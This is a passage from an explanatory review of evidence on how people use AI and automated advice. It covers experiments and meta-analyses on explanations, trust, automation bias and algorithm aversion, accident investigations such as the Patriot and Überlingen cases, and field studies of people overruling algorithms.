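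Most of these systems predated the widespread use of generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI and found a similar pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). Only 54 experiments had tested the AI alone, so the second figure rests on much less evidence.

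In this newer analysis, people gained more from AI when it gave explanations (*p* = 0.002). This seems to conflict with the earlier results, but the comparison is again between different experiments, and those with explanations may also have used more capable systems or tasks better suited to AI. Vaccaro and colleagues call the result exploratory, and they did not correct for having tested many features. They report no similar link between explanations and whether a person and AI together outperformed the better of the two working alone.

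### Whether feedback makes explanations useful

People might need practice before they can use explanations well. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten included outcome feedback, which means telling people the correct answer as they go along. The typical experiment was one session of about 30 cases with no practice or feedback, so people had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable.

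When people had explanations and feedback, they and the AI together outperformed the better of the two alone by 0.30, though this estimate is very uncertain (95% interval −0.18 to 0.48). When people had explanations without feedback, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11). Berger and colleagues estimated a 97% probability that feedback was associated with better results in experiments with explanations. They found no clear link in experiments without explanations.

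This is a plausible account of why explanations usually fail to help, but the evidence for it is weak. None of the experiments randomly varied feedback, so the ones that gave feedback may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues adjusted for other features one at a time, and the direction of the result did not change. They also count 172 results with explanations, without explaining why the original meta-analysis lists 142.

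Only four of the ten papers with feedback also tested explanations, including one by Bansal and colleagues. The workers in that study judged beer reviews better than the AI did, but no better with LIME's highlights than without them. An experiment can therefore combine feedback, explanations and good results even if the explanations didn't help. In Srinivasan and Thomason's study, doctors also learned the correct answer after each case, and constant explanations still reduced their accuracy.

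A better test would randomly assign people to receive explanations, feedback, both or neither. If Berger and colleagues are right, explanations should add more to advice when people also get feedback.

### How trust can rise without better decisions

The results for trust and accuracy are on different scales. In an experiment where half the participants saw explanations, a correlation of 0.196 would correspond to a *g* of about 0.40, which is over four times Haag's estimate of how much explanations add to accuracy. The conversion is rough because some of the correlations may not come from such experiments.

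Both results could be true if explanations change people's opinion of a system but not what they do. An explanation might have given Melissa Beebe a better opinion of her sepsis alert, for example, but she followed it without one.

Explanations could also lead people to follow more of both the right and the wrong outputs, so that the gains and losses cancel out. In the earlier example, User B followed 64 of an aid's 80 right answers and 6 of its 20 wrong ones, and got 78 questions right. If explanations led her to follow five more of each, she would accept 80 answers instead of 70 and probably report more trust, but she would still get 78 right.

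The gains and losses balance only because User B's acceptance rose much more for wrong answers (25 percentage points) than for right ones (6 points). If it had risen by 5 points for both, she would have followed four more right answers and one more wrong one, a net gain of three correct answers. A general increase in trust should therefore improve accuracy when a system is usually right. It would make no difference if the system were right half the time, like Theta in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

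Some evidence suggests that people respond to explanations without judging their content. Afroogh and colleagues cite an experiment in which people treated explanations as "a general signal of competence", so the mere presence of an explanation could increase trust and over-reliance. They also describe a study of brain imaging in which fluent reasons from GPT-4 led people to defer to wrong recommendations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, clinicians' stated trust was 17.5% higher with explanations than with the AI's advice alone, but they trusted its low-confidence and high-confidence predictions equally.

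### How well this account holds up

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a review, reports that explanations increased trust in 24 of 33 assessments and that diagnostic performance improved in 23 of 34 studies, so performance improved about as often as trust did. But many of these studies compared doctors before and after they received AI help, so the improvement may have come from the AI's advice rather than the explanations. In one study, accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with AI assistance that included explanations. Counting positive results also gives a tiny improvement as much weight as a large one.

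Heterogeneity is a bigger problem for the trust result than for Haag's comparison with advice alone. When Haag removed five unusual results from that comparison, *I*² fell from 50% to 15% and the average barely changed, at 0.10. Explanations therefore added little to accuracy in most of the experiments. Effects on trust seem to depend more on the explanation. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* summarises a review by Rosenbacke and colleagues, who found that clear, clinically relevant explanations could increase clinicians' trust, while confusing ones could reduce it or have no effect.

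*Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a 2025 review with "meta-analysis" in its subtitle, gives no average effect because the studies differed too much in their clinical tasks, data and outcome measures.

Publication bias could also exaggerate the effect on trust. If researchers publish positive results more readily, small studies with weak results will be missing, and the remaining small studies will tend to report larger effects than large studies do. Haag tested for this pattern and did not find it. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found it for the gain of human-AI teams over people working alone, but not for the teams' shortfall against the better of the human or the AI alone. Atf and Lewis checked for it by looking at a graph, which is less reliable than a formal test. Even if the true correlation with trust were half as large as they reported, it would correspond to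 a *g* of about 0.20, still twice Haag's figure for accuracy.

Differences in how studies measure trust are harder to account for. When people rate both how well a system explains itself and how much they trust it, those who like the system may rate both highly, even if the explanations had no effect on their trust. Interviews and observation may measure something else. The evidence that explanations add little to accuracy is therefore stronger than the evidence that they increase trust.

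None of these meta-analyses combines trust and accuracy scores from the same people, and Haag's accuracy measure does not separate right advice from wrong advice. An average near zero could mean that explanations changed nothing, or that they led people to follow more of both the good and the bad advice. The difference matters when following bad advice does more harm than rejecting good advice.

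## Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice: experiments and accident investigations

Experiments on automation bias and algorithm aversion measure how often people follow wrong advice and how often they reject right advice, mostly using aids that give no explanation.

### Automation bias on a flight simulator

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published a classic experiment on automation bias in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, gives the details. Eighty students each worked alone on a simple flight simulator. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges entered a red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers warned them that the aid could make mistakes but that the map and gauges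 were always right.

Of the 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six, and recommended the wrong response to another six. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed only 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong recommendations, although the map or gauges in front of them contradicted the recommendations.

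| Average number of correct responses | With aid | Without aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events the aid did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events with a wrong recommendation (calculated) | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

If every event is equally important, the students did better overall with the aid. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the 12 events where the aid failed. But if errors on those 12 events were more than about 1.8 times as serious as errors on the others, the students would have been better off without the aid.

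On average, the students underestimated the aid, believing it announced 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. However, those who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility followed more of its wrong recommendations (a correlation of 0.66).

In a follow-up experiment with 144 students, adding a second crew member reduced neither type of error, although that person also had multiplication problems to solve. Neither adding the word "verify" to each recommendation nor telling students that they must check every one helped. Students who had learned about automation bias beforehand followed 2.6 of the six wrong recommendations, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. This suggests that the awareness of automation bias that the EU's AI Act calls for may reduce errors of commission but not omission.

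Pilots make these errors too. Aviation Today (2000) describes a simulation in which pilots received a false message of an engine fire. The researchers had reminded them of five other indicators they could check, but nearly all the pilots shut the engine down. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. People's statements about how they would use a machine may therefore be a poor guide to how they actually use it.

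### Attention and reliability

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey argue that both types of error depend on attention. People with several tasks look less often at whatever the machine is handling. They then miss problems the machine misses, and may not see evidence against its advice. Parasuraman and Manzey found that this happens to experts as well as novices, and that training and instructions do not prevent it.

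The simulator experiment partly supports this account, since the joystick task demanded constant attention. But students with the aid did no better at that task than students without it, so if they spent less time watching the gauges, the extra time did not improve their flying.

More reliable machines can make people less careful. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. This fits the earlier inequality for when to check an output, since fewer checks are worth the effort when errors are rare. Some missed errors may therefore result from a sensible policy, as long as people correctly judge how likely an error is and how much harm it could do.

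A radiologist may also look at a tumour without taking it in, or notice it and dismiss it because the AI did not mark it. AuntMinnie's news report *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a pilot study by Yan Chen and colleagues that used eye-tracking cameras. Ten specialists read mammograms unaided and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. When the AI failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 39%, compared with 71% when they had read the same cases unaided.

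The readers fixated on about 6% fewer points per second (0.44 instead of 0.47), and each fixation was about 4% shorter (0.54 seconds instead of 0.56), while the detection rate fell by nearly half. They probably missed many of the cancers for reasons other than looking less, although an average for the whole image might not show a failure to look at one important spot.

False marks did not mislead these readers. In cases where the AI marked something harmless, they correctly cleared 39% with its help and 21% without it. On one normal mammogram, the AI placed three marks, all with suspicion scores of 35% or lower. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked this image when they worked alone, but only two did with the AI. The low scores may have reassured them, which helped here but would be dangerous if the AI gave a low score to a cancer.

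### How much experience protects people

Wrong advice misled radiologists more in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. For each one, they saw a rating that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

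| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The difference between the two columns overstates the harm from wrong advice, because it also includes the benefit of right advice. Suppose an inexperienced radiologist working alone would rate 65% of mammograms correctly. Right suggestions would then add about 15 percentage points and wrong ones would subtract about 45, but the table shows only the combined difference of 60 points. The experiment had no unaided readings, so the actual size of each effect is unknown. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate.

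Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, which did include unaided readings. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on brain scans. When the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable 23% of the time, compared with 63% without the AI. Very experienced readers did so 63% of the time with or without the AI. But each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the study could have missed a moderate effect on the very experienced readers.

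### Doctors and language models

Language models might mislead doctors more easily than a mark on a scan would, because they write fluently and sound confident. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises this possibility but identifies no study that tested it directly. Several recent trials have, however, measured how doctors respond to a language model's mistakes.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. If the whole difference came from the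 three altered cases, the gap on those cases was about 23 percentage points. No group worked without ChatGPT, so this gap again combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of right advice.

Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, separated following wrong advice from making the same mistake independently. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation and suggested diagnoses, but the doctors could see its suggestions in only some consultations. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% of the time if they could not.

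About 70% of the apparent over-reliance might therefore have happened anyway, because the cases were hard enough to mislead both doctors and the AI. The remaining difference of 17 points was not statistically significant, although a study of this size could easily miss a real effect. Overall, the AI raised the share of consultations with a correct diagnosis among the doctor's three permitted ones from 62.3% to 74.6%. One author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

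Telling doctors which recommendations to doubt may help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors diagnosed six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers again planted errors in three recommendations. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both additions together, so the traffic lights alone may have caused the improvement. The traffic lights would help less if all the models made the same mistakes, which is more likely with natural errors than with planted ones.

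None of these doctors was treating a real patient, but *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real clinics. The researchers compared the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help and doctors who did not, and a classifier could barely tell the two sets apart. They consider this compelling evidence that the doctors did not simply adopt what the chatbot wrote. But if the chatbot usually reached the same conclusions as the doctors, the notes would have looked similar anyway. The comparison does not show what the doctors would do if the chatbot's assessment were wrong.

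The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a panel of over 100 experts, concludes that evidence of automation bias with generative AI has accumulated, and that the size of the bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether users are accountable for the result. In one experiment it describes, 2,784 people reviewed annotations suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. The effect of effort supports Vasconcelos and colleagues' account of over-reliance.

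People who use a machine for a long time may also gradually lose the skill they need to recognise its mistakes, if a study cited by the panel holds up. After several months of using AI, clinicians in the study were about 6% worse at detecting tumours without it.

### Why people abandon a better forecaster

Algorithm aversion got its name from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Algorithm aversion* (2015). In their experiments, people predicted outcomes such as how well business students would do, and chose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or on a human's, usually their own. People who had first seen the model's forecasts and errors were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the human forecaster.

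People seemed to forgive mistakes by a human more easily than similar mistakes by the model, perhaps because they expect a person to learn from a mistake and a model to repeat it. That expectation can be a sound reason to reject a model with a correctable fault. But in a task that involves a lot of luck, every forecaster makes errors, so the right comparison is between their average errors.

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts. People predicting students' test scores were about as willing to use the model when they could change its forecasts by two percentile points as by ten. This suggests that people want some control but do not need much. A tight limit also keeps the final forecasts close to the model's, so even bad adjustments do little damage.

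Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite preference in *Algorithm appreciation*. They asked people to make estimates, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph or a song's position in the charts, then showed them advice. Everyone doing a given task saw the same advice, but some believed it came from an algorithm and others believed it came from other people. Participants moved their estimates further towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm.

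Two differences between the experiments help reconcile these findings. First, Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, whereas the people who turned against the model in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments had seen its errors. Second, the experiments offered different alternatives to the algorithm. Someone can prefer an algorithm's advice to a stranger's and still prefer their own judgement to both. Logg and colleagues found that the preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. Similarly, most students in the camouflaged-soldier experiments bet on their own answers over the aid's, even though the aid performed better.

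Logg and colleagues found that national security professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did and made less accurate forecasts as a result, because the advice was better than their own judgement. Expert radiologists, by contrast, benefited from trusting themselves when the AI was wrong. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) found that trust also varied with the task: people trusted algorithms less for tasks that seemed subjective, such as recommending a romantic partner, than for tasks that seemed objective.

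### Both errors in the same population

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested whether the same population can both follow wrong advice and reject right advice. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to look at an aircraft, and had to decide from the shape of its wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave them advice, which was right or wrong at random, and they could change their answer.

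People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much, and over-reliance levelled off among those with the most knowledge and experience. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their understanding of a subject. But most of the people who scored highest on knowledge and experience were not experts. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered the questions about AI correctly, so a high score mostly reflected having used AI or heard about it. People with more experience of AI may also differ in other ways that affect how they use advice.

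In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared their results with those of 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. After adjusting for differences such as age, sex and background in AI, they estimated that cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer about 8% of the time and members of the public about 18%. They suggest that West Point's training in AI and military decisions may explain the difference.

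Skill at the task may also have contributed. In five practice rounds, the cadets were right 77% of the time and the public only 52%, which is close to chance. People who are guessing have little to lose by taking someone else's answer. The difference between the groups remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds give only a rough measure of skill.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as well tested (8.5%) as when they described it as still in testing (4.6%). The cadets changed their answers about equally often for AI advisers (6.5%) and human ones (6.1%), so any reluctance to take advice was not specific to algorithms.

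Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected right advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%. They conclude that people reject right advice much more often than they follow wrong advice. However, these figures appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, and only about half of those rounds contained right advice. If so, participants would have "rejected" around 90% of the AI's right answers.

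This is probably because the researchers counted people as following advice only if they switched answers. Someone who identified an aircraft correctly and then saw the AI agree would have no reason to switch, but could still count as having rejected right advice. The paper describes a filter that should have left only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant. But the design would produce about 1,560 of the easier AI rounds for the public without the filter, and the paper reports 1,592, so the filter may not have been applied. The comparison between cadets and the public on wrong advice is more informative than the reported rates of algorithm aversion.

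### What accident investigators found

Unlike these experiments, accident investigations show how people use machines when lives depend on the result. But they are a biased sample, because nobody opens an inquiry when an operator correctly ignores a false alarm or when following a machine prevents a crash. Investigations can therefore show how an error happened, but not how common such errors are.

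During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, the Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired after checking for the electronic signal that identifies friendly aircraft and receiving none, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed.

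The board found that the system's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad. It also found that the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system, without focusing on how to identify false alarms. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

In the second case, the crew saw what looked like an incoming ballistic missile but was really a US Navy F/A-18 or a false track. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes how a commander ordered the battery to ready its launchers. The system was in its automatic firing mode, so it launched without a separate decision to fire. The human error was less in believing the classification than in misunderstanding what the system would do next.

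Horowitz and Kahn describe the two accidents as combined human and machine failures, made more likely by an organisation that relied on automated settings by default. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, pointed out that real threats were rare. Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles during the campaign, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. As with the sepsis alert, even a low rate of false alarms could produce more false targets than real ones. A nurse can take a few minutes to check a sepsis alert, but a Patriot crew that waits for more evidence may let a real missile through.

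A system that gives no warning can mislead people as much as one that gives wrong advice. On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. According to the official account, the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. It first classified her as a vehicle and then changed its classification several times. As Fortune (2019) reported, the system's design made no allowance for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

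The car gave the operator no warning until a fraction of a second before impact. Bus & Motorcoach News quotes the investigators' finding that she had been looking for an extended period towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Soon after the crash, she had told the NTSB that she was monitoring the driving system's display and had not been using her phones. In their final report, the investigators rejected this account and concluded that her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. They gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash.

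The investigators also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators badly and doing too little about automation complacency, the loss of vigilance that comes from relying on a machine. Uber had designed the car to wait one second after detecting a danger before emergency braking, partly to avoid braking for false alarms. It relied on the operator to step in, which required constant attention from someone who had very little to do on most trips.

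Rejecting correct advice from a machine can be just as deadly. On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo plane were on course to collide over Überlingen in southern Germany. An air traffic controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, the Tupolev's automatic collision-avoidance system instructed them to climb, while the Boeing's system instructed its crew to descend. The Boeing's crew descended as instructed. The Tupolev's crew also descended, following the controller, who had repeated his order. The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board the two planes.

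According to the German investigators, the immediate causes were that the controller noticed the danger too late and that the Tupolev's crew descended against the system's instruction. They also found that the international rules on using the system were incomplete and partly contradictory. The crew might have rejected the right advice without any aversion to algorithms, since they had to choose between it and a conflicting instruction from a human authority. Their decision would have looked like good judgement if the controller had been right and the system wrong.

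Even with full records, it can be hard to say whether a crew rejected a machine's output. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner with 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this output. The US Navy's investigation makes this less clear. The system's recordings showed an aircraft climbing along a commercial route and sending a civilian code, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them and identified it as an Iranian F-14 fighter.

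The investigators thought that stress and an expectation of attack had made the crew distort what they saw. The equipment made the mistake easier because it showed altitude as a number, so the crew had to compare successive readings to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. One operator had also picked up a military code, probably from another aircraft at the airport Flight 655 had left. Investigators who already know the aircraft was an airliner can pick out the readings that proved it, but the crew had only minutes to do so while their ship was fighting Iranian gunboats.

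## Field studies of people who can overrule an algorithm

Field studies, unlike accident reports and short experiments, follow people at their own jobs, where they can overrule an algorithm every day. One study directly addresses whether people second-guess an algorithm more when they can see how it works.

### Stock recommendations at a fashion company

At Tapestry, the company behind Coach and Kate Spade, allocators decide how many of each product to send to each store. DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues ran a field experiment there with two algorithms, reported in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (2022). According to Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, the recommendations for half of the decisions came from a rule that allocators could read, a weighted average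 of the previous three weeks' sales. The rest came from a machine learning model that was much harder to interpret and used 16 weeks of sales, along with information such as promotions and holidays.

Both algorithms made recommendations that conflicted with the allocators' first judgement. When allocators felt very uncertain, they accepted the opaque model's recommendations more often than the readable rule's, and their decisions turned out better. Algorithm quality could explain the difference in results only partly, because even where the two performed about equally well, allocators who overruled the readable rule caused more stockouts and lower sales and revenue.

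DeStefano and colleagues then held 31 interviews with 14 employees: ten decision makers, two managers and two of the algorithms' developers. When the readable rule recommended something surprising, allocators tried to work out why. They made up stories linking the sales figures to the recommendation, decided they had found the fault, and overruled the recommendation. DeStefano and colleagues call this overconfident troubleshooting, because the allocators believed they understood the process better than they did. The allocators could not do this with the opaque model because they had no rule to examine.

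An allocator can correctly identify a flaw in an algorithm and still make the result worse by overruling it. Suppose a store sold 14, 14 and 36 handbags in the last three weeks, and the rule gives the latest week half the weight and the other two a quarter each, so it recommends sending 25. The allocator knows the third week included a promotion, which the rule doesn't account for, so she sends 14. But the promotion also won some new customers, and 20 people want the bag. Her correction loses six sales, whereas the rule would have left five bags unsold.

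*Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* examines censorship bias among supermarket staff who can change an automated system's orders. When they reduce an order, it is mostly because they expect a slump in demand and want to avoid waste. If they are wrong, the shelf empties, which the paper calls a self-inflicted stockout. Staff may never find out about the mistake, because the sales record shows only what the store had in stock to sell. A store with 14 bags of a product can sell at most 14, so the record will seem to prove them right.

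DeStefano and colleagues' explanation is plausible, but their experiment cannot show that readability was the cause, because the opaque model also used more data. An allocator who knew about a promotion had good reason to doubt a rule that ignored promotions, and less reason to doubt a model that included them. Comparing cases in which the algorithms did equally well reduces this problem but does not remove it, because two algorithms with the same average error can make different mistakes. A three-week average, for example, makes errors that any experienced allocator would recognise, such as those just before a holiday.

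A cleaner test would give everyone the same recommendations but show the formula to only some people, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did with apartment prices. Seeing the formula did not make their participants more inclined to second-guess the model. But those participants were members of the public, who lacked the years of experience that could have made the allocators overconfident about what sells.

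Allocators also knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test the opaque model, which gave them another reason to accept it. DeStefano and colleagues call this "social proofing" and attribute the higher acceptance to peers' involvement combined with allocators' inability to question the model. The experiment cannot separate the two, so allocators might have accepted the readable rule just as often if it had come with the same endorsement.

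Whatever the cause, professionals accepted an algorithm they could not understand and did well with it. This is good evidence that acceptance does not require an explanation, and it fits Babic and colleagues' view that people can trust a testing process instead. It is weaker evidence that explanations do harm. All of this evidence comes from a single company, and in June 2026 MIT Sloan still listed the study as a working paper, with no journal version.

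### Hiring managers and bail judges

People who overrule an algorithm often say they have information the algorithm lacks. Hoffman, Kahn and Li tested this in *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), using records from 15 firms that recruited for low-skilled service jobs. The firms had introduced an online test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red, with green the most promising. Managers saw the ratings but could hire whomever they liked. After the firms introduced the test, new employees stayed in their jobs about 15% longer.

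Managers sometimes hired a yellow applicant while a green one was available. Among managers choosing from similar pools of applicants, those who made more of these exceptions hired people who left sooner. If managers had made exceptions because they noticed something the test missed, these hires should have been at least as good as everyone else's. Where Hoffman and colleagues had data on output, they found no sign that managers were accepting shorter stays in return for higher productivity. They conclude that managers often overruled the test because of bias or error. The result is an average, so it does not mean that every exception was a mistake.

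Overrides are harder to evaluate when the decision prevents anyone from observing the outcome. If a judge detains a defendant whom an algorithm would have released, nobody can know whether that person would have missed a court date or committed a crime. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang relied on the fact that courts assign bail cases to judges more or less at random. Different judges therefore see similar defendants, and lenient judges release some people whom stricter judges would have detained. The researchers used those people's later behavior to help estimate how the algorithm would have performed if it had released the same share of defendants as a given judge.

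By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most of them did no better than if they had overridden recommendations at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Angelova and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the better judges made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and were less likely to overreact to striking events.

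A court that took away every judge's power to overrule the algorithm would improve most judges' decisions but lose what the best judges add. To do better, it would have to identify the best judges, who can't easily tell who they are because judges learn about the released defendants who get into trouble but never about the detained ones who would have been fine. The hiring managers had a similar problem, because they did not see how the applicants they rejected would have turned out.

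### When overruling helped

The clearest case of useful overrides comes from a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there use a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide which reports the county should investigate. For the highest scores, the county investigates by default, and a call worker needs a supervisor's approval to do otherwise. For a time, a technical fault fed some wrong data into the model, so workers saw incorrect scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova recalculated the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions.

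Workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when they needed approval to override it. They caught mistakes without knowing about the fault or having the score explained, because they had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records to form their own view of the risk. An important limit of the study is that a "wrong" score means one calculated from bad data, and De-Arteaga and colleagues could not know for every case whether the child was really in danger.

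Overriding an algorithm can help with some products and hurt with others. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) ran a field experiment at a car-parts retailer where merchants could override a tool that decided which products to stock. The overrides reduced profitability by nearly 6% overall but increased it for products whose sales were still growing. Past sales are probably a poor guide to such products, so a merchant's knowledge is more useful. According to Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, people can improve a forecast when they know about a special event that the system doesn't account for, such as a strike at a supplier.

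At Zalando, a large European online retailer, algorithms set most prices, and managers can step in to change them. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues measured the effect of these interventions in two field experiments. Some helped the company and others hurt it. The researchers could predict to some extent which interventions would help, so a company could use software to block the worst ones and allow the rest. Managers overseeing one algorithm would then need another algorithm's approval to intervene. The software would also need many past interventions to learn from, which a hospital with only a few contested diagnoses may not have, unlike a firm that changes thousands of prices.

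Some decisions go worse when nobody exercises discretion. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, worked with Peru's environmental enforcement agency, where either a manager or an algorithm, chosen at random, gave analysts their list of cases. The share of cases finished on time was 5 percentage points lower with the algorithm. Managers may know which analysts are quick with which kinds of case, and the algorithm did not make up for that. Some cases also came with an automated suggestion for a completion date, which raised the share finished on time by about 4 percentage points.

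Bianchi and Brière (2024) studied investors who could follow or ignore advice from a robo-adviser, a program that recommends trades when a portfolio drifts too far from its owner's target. According to *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, investors who used the program paid more attention to their portfolios, rebalanced more often and earned higher returns, and leaving the final decision to them instead of automating it cost very little. The investors had set the targets themselves, which may have made the recommendations easy to agree with.

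People can also keep control by giving the algorithm little weight. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports an experiment with 19,545 applications in a real admissions cycle at a selective American college. Admissions officers saw an algorithmic score next to each application, which came at random from one of two about equally accurate models. An applicant could score well under one model and less well under the other, but the officers' decisions hardly depended on which score they saw. This protects applicants from the random choice of model, but it could also mean that the scores had little influence at all and so were of little use to the officers.

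### Why some radiologists used the AI's results

People who can overrule a machine may do so after careful thought or without any. *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) examines how this happens in practice. The researchers spent ten months and over 500 hours watching radiologists at Urbanside, their name for a teaching hospital in a large American city. They followed 40 radiologists in three departments, covering lung cancer, breast cancer and bone age (an estimate of how mature a child's skeleton is), and took notes on more than 1,000 diagnoses.

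Each of the three departments had its own AI tool, which used neural networks, had good published results and gave no reasons for its outputs. The radiologists formed their own opinion before clicking to see the AI's result, and the two often differed. "How can you trust the machine that much?" asked one lung specialist, who pointed out that she was still responsible for the diagnosis.

Of the three departments, only the lung specialists regularly took the AI results into account. The others mostly ignored the results or accepted them without much thought. A log of clicks would not have revealed this difference, because it would have shown all three departments using AI.

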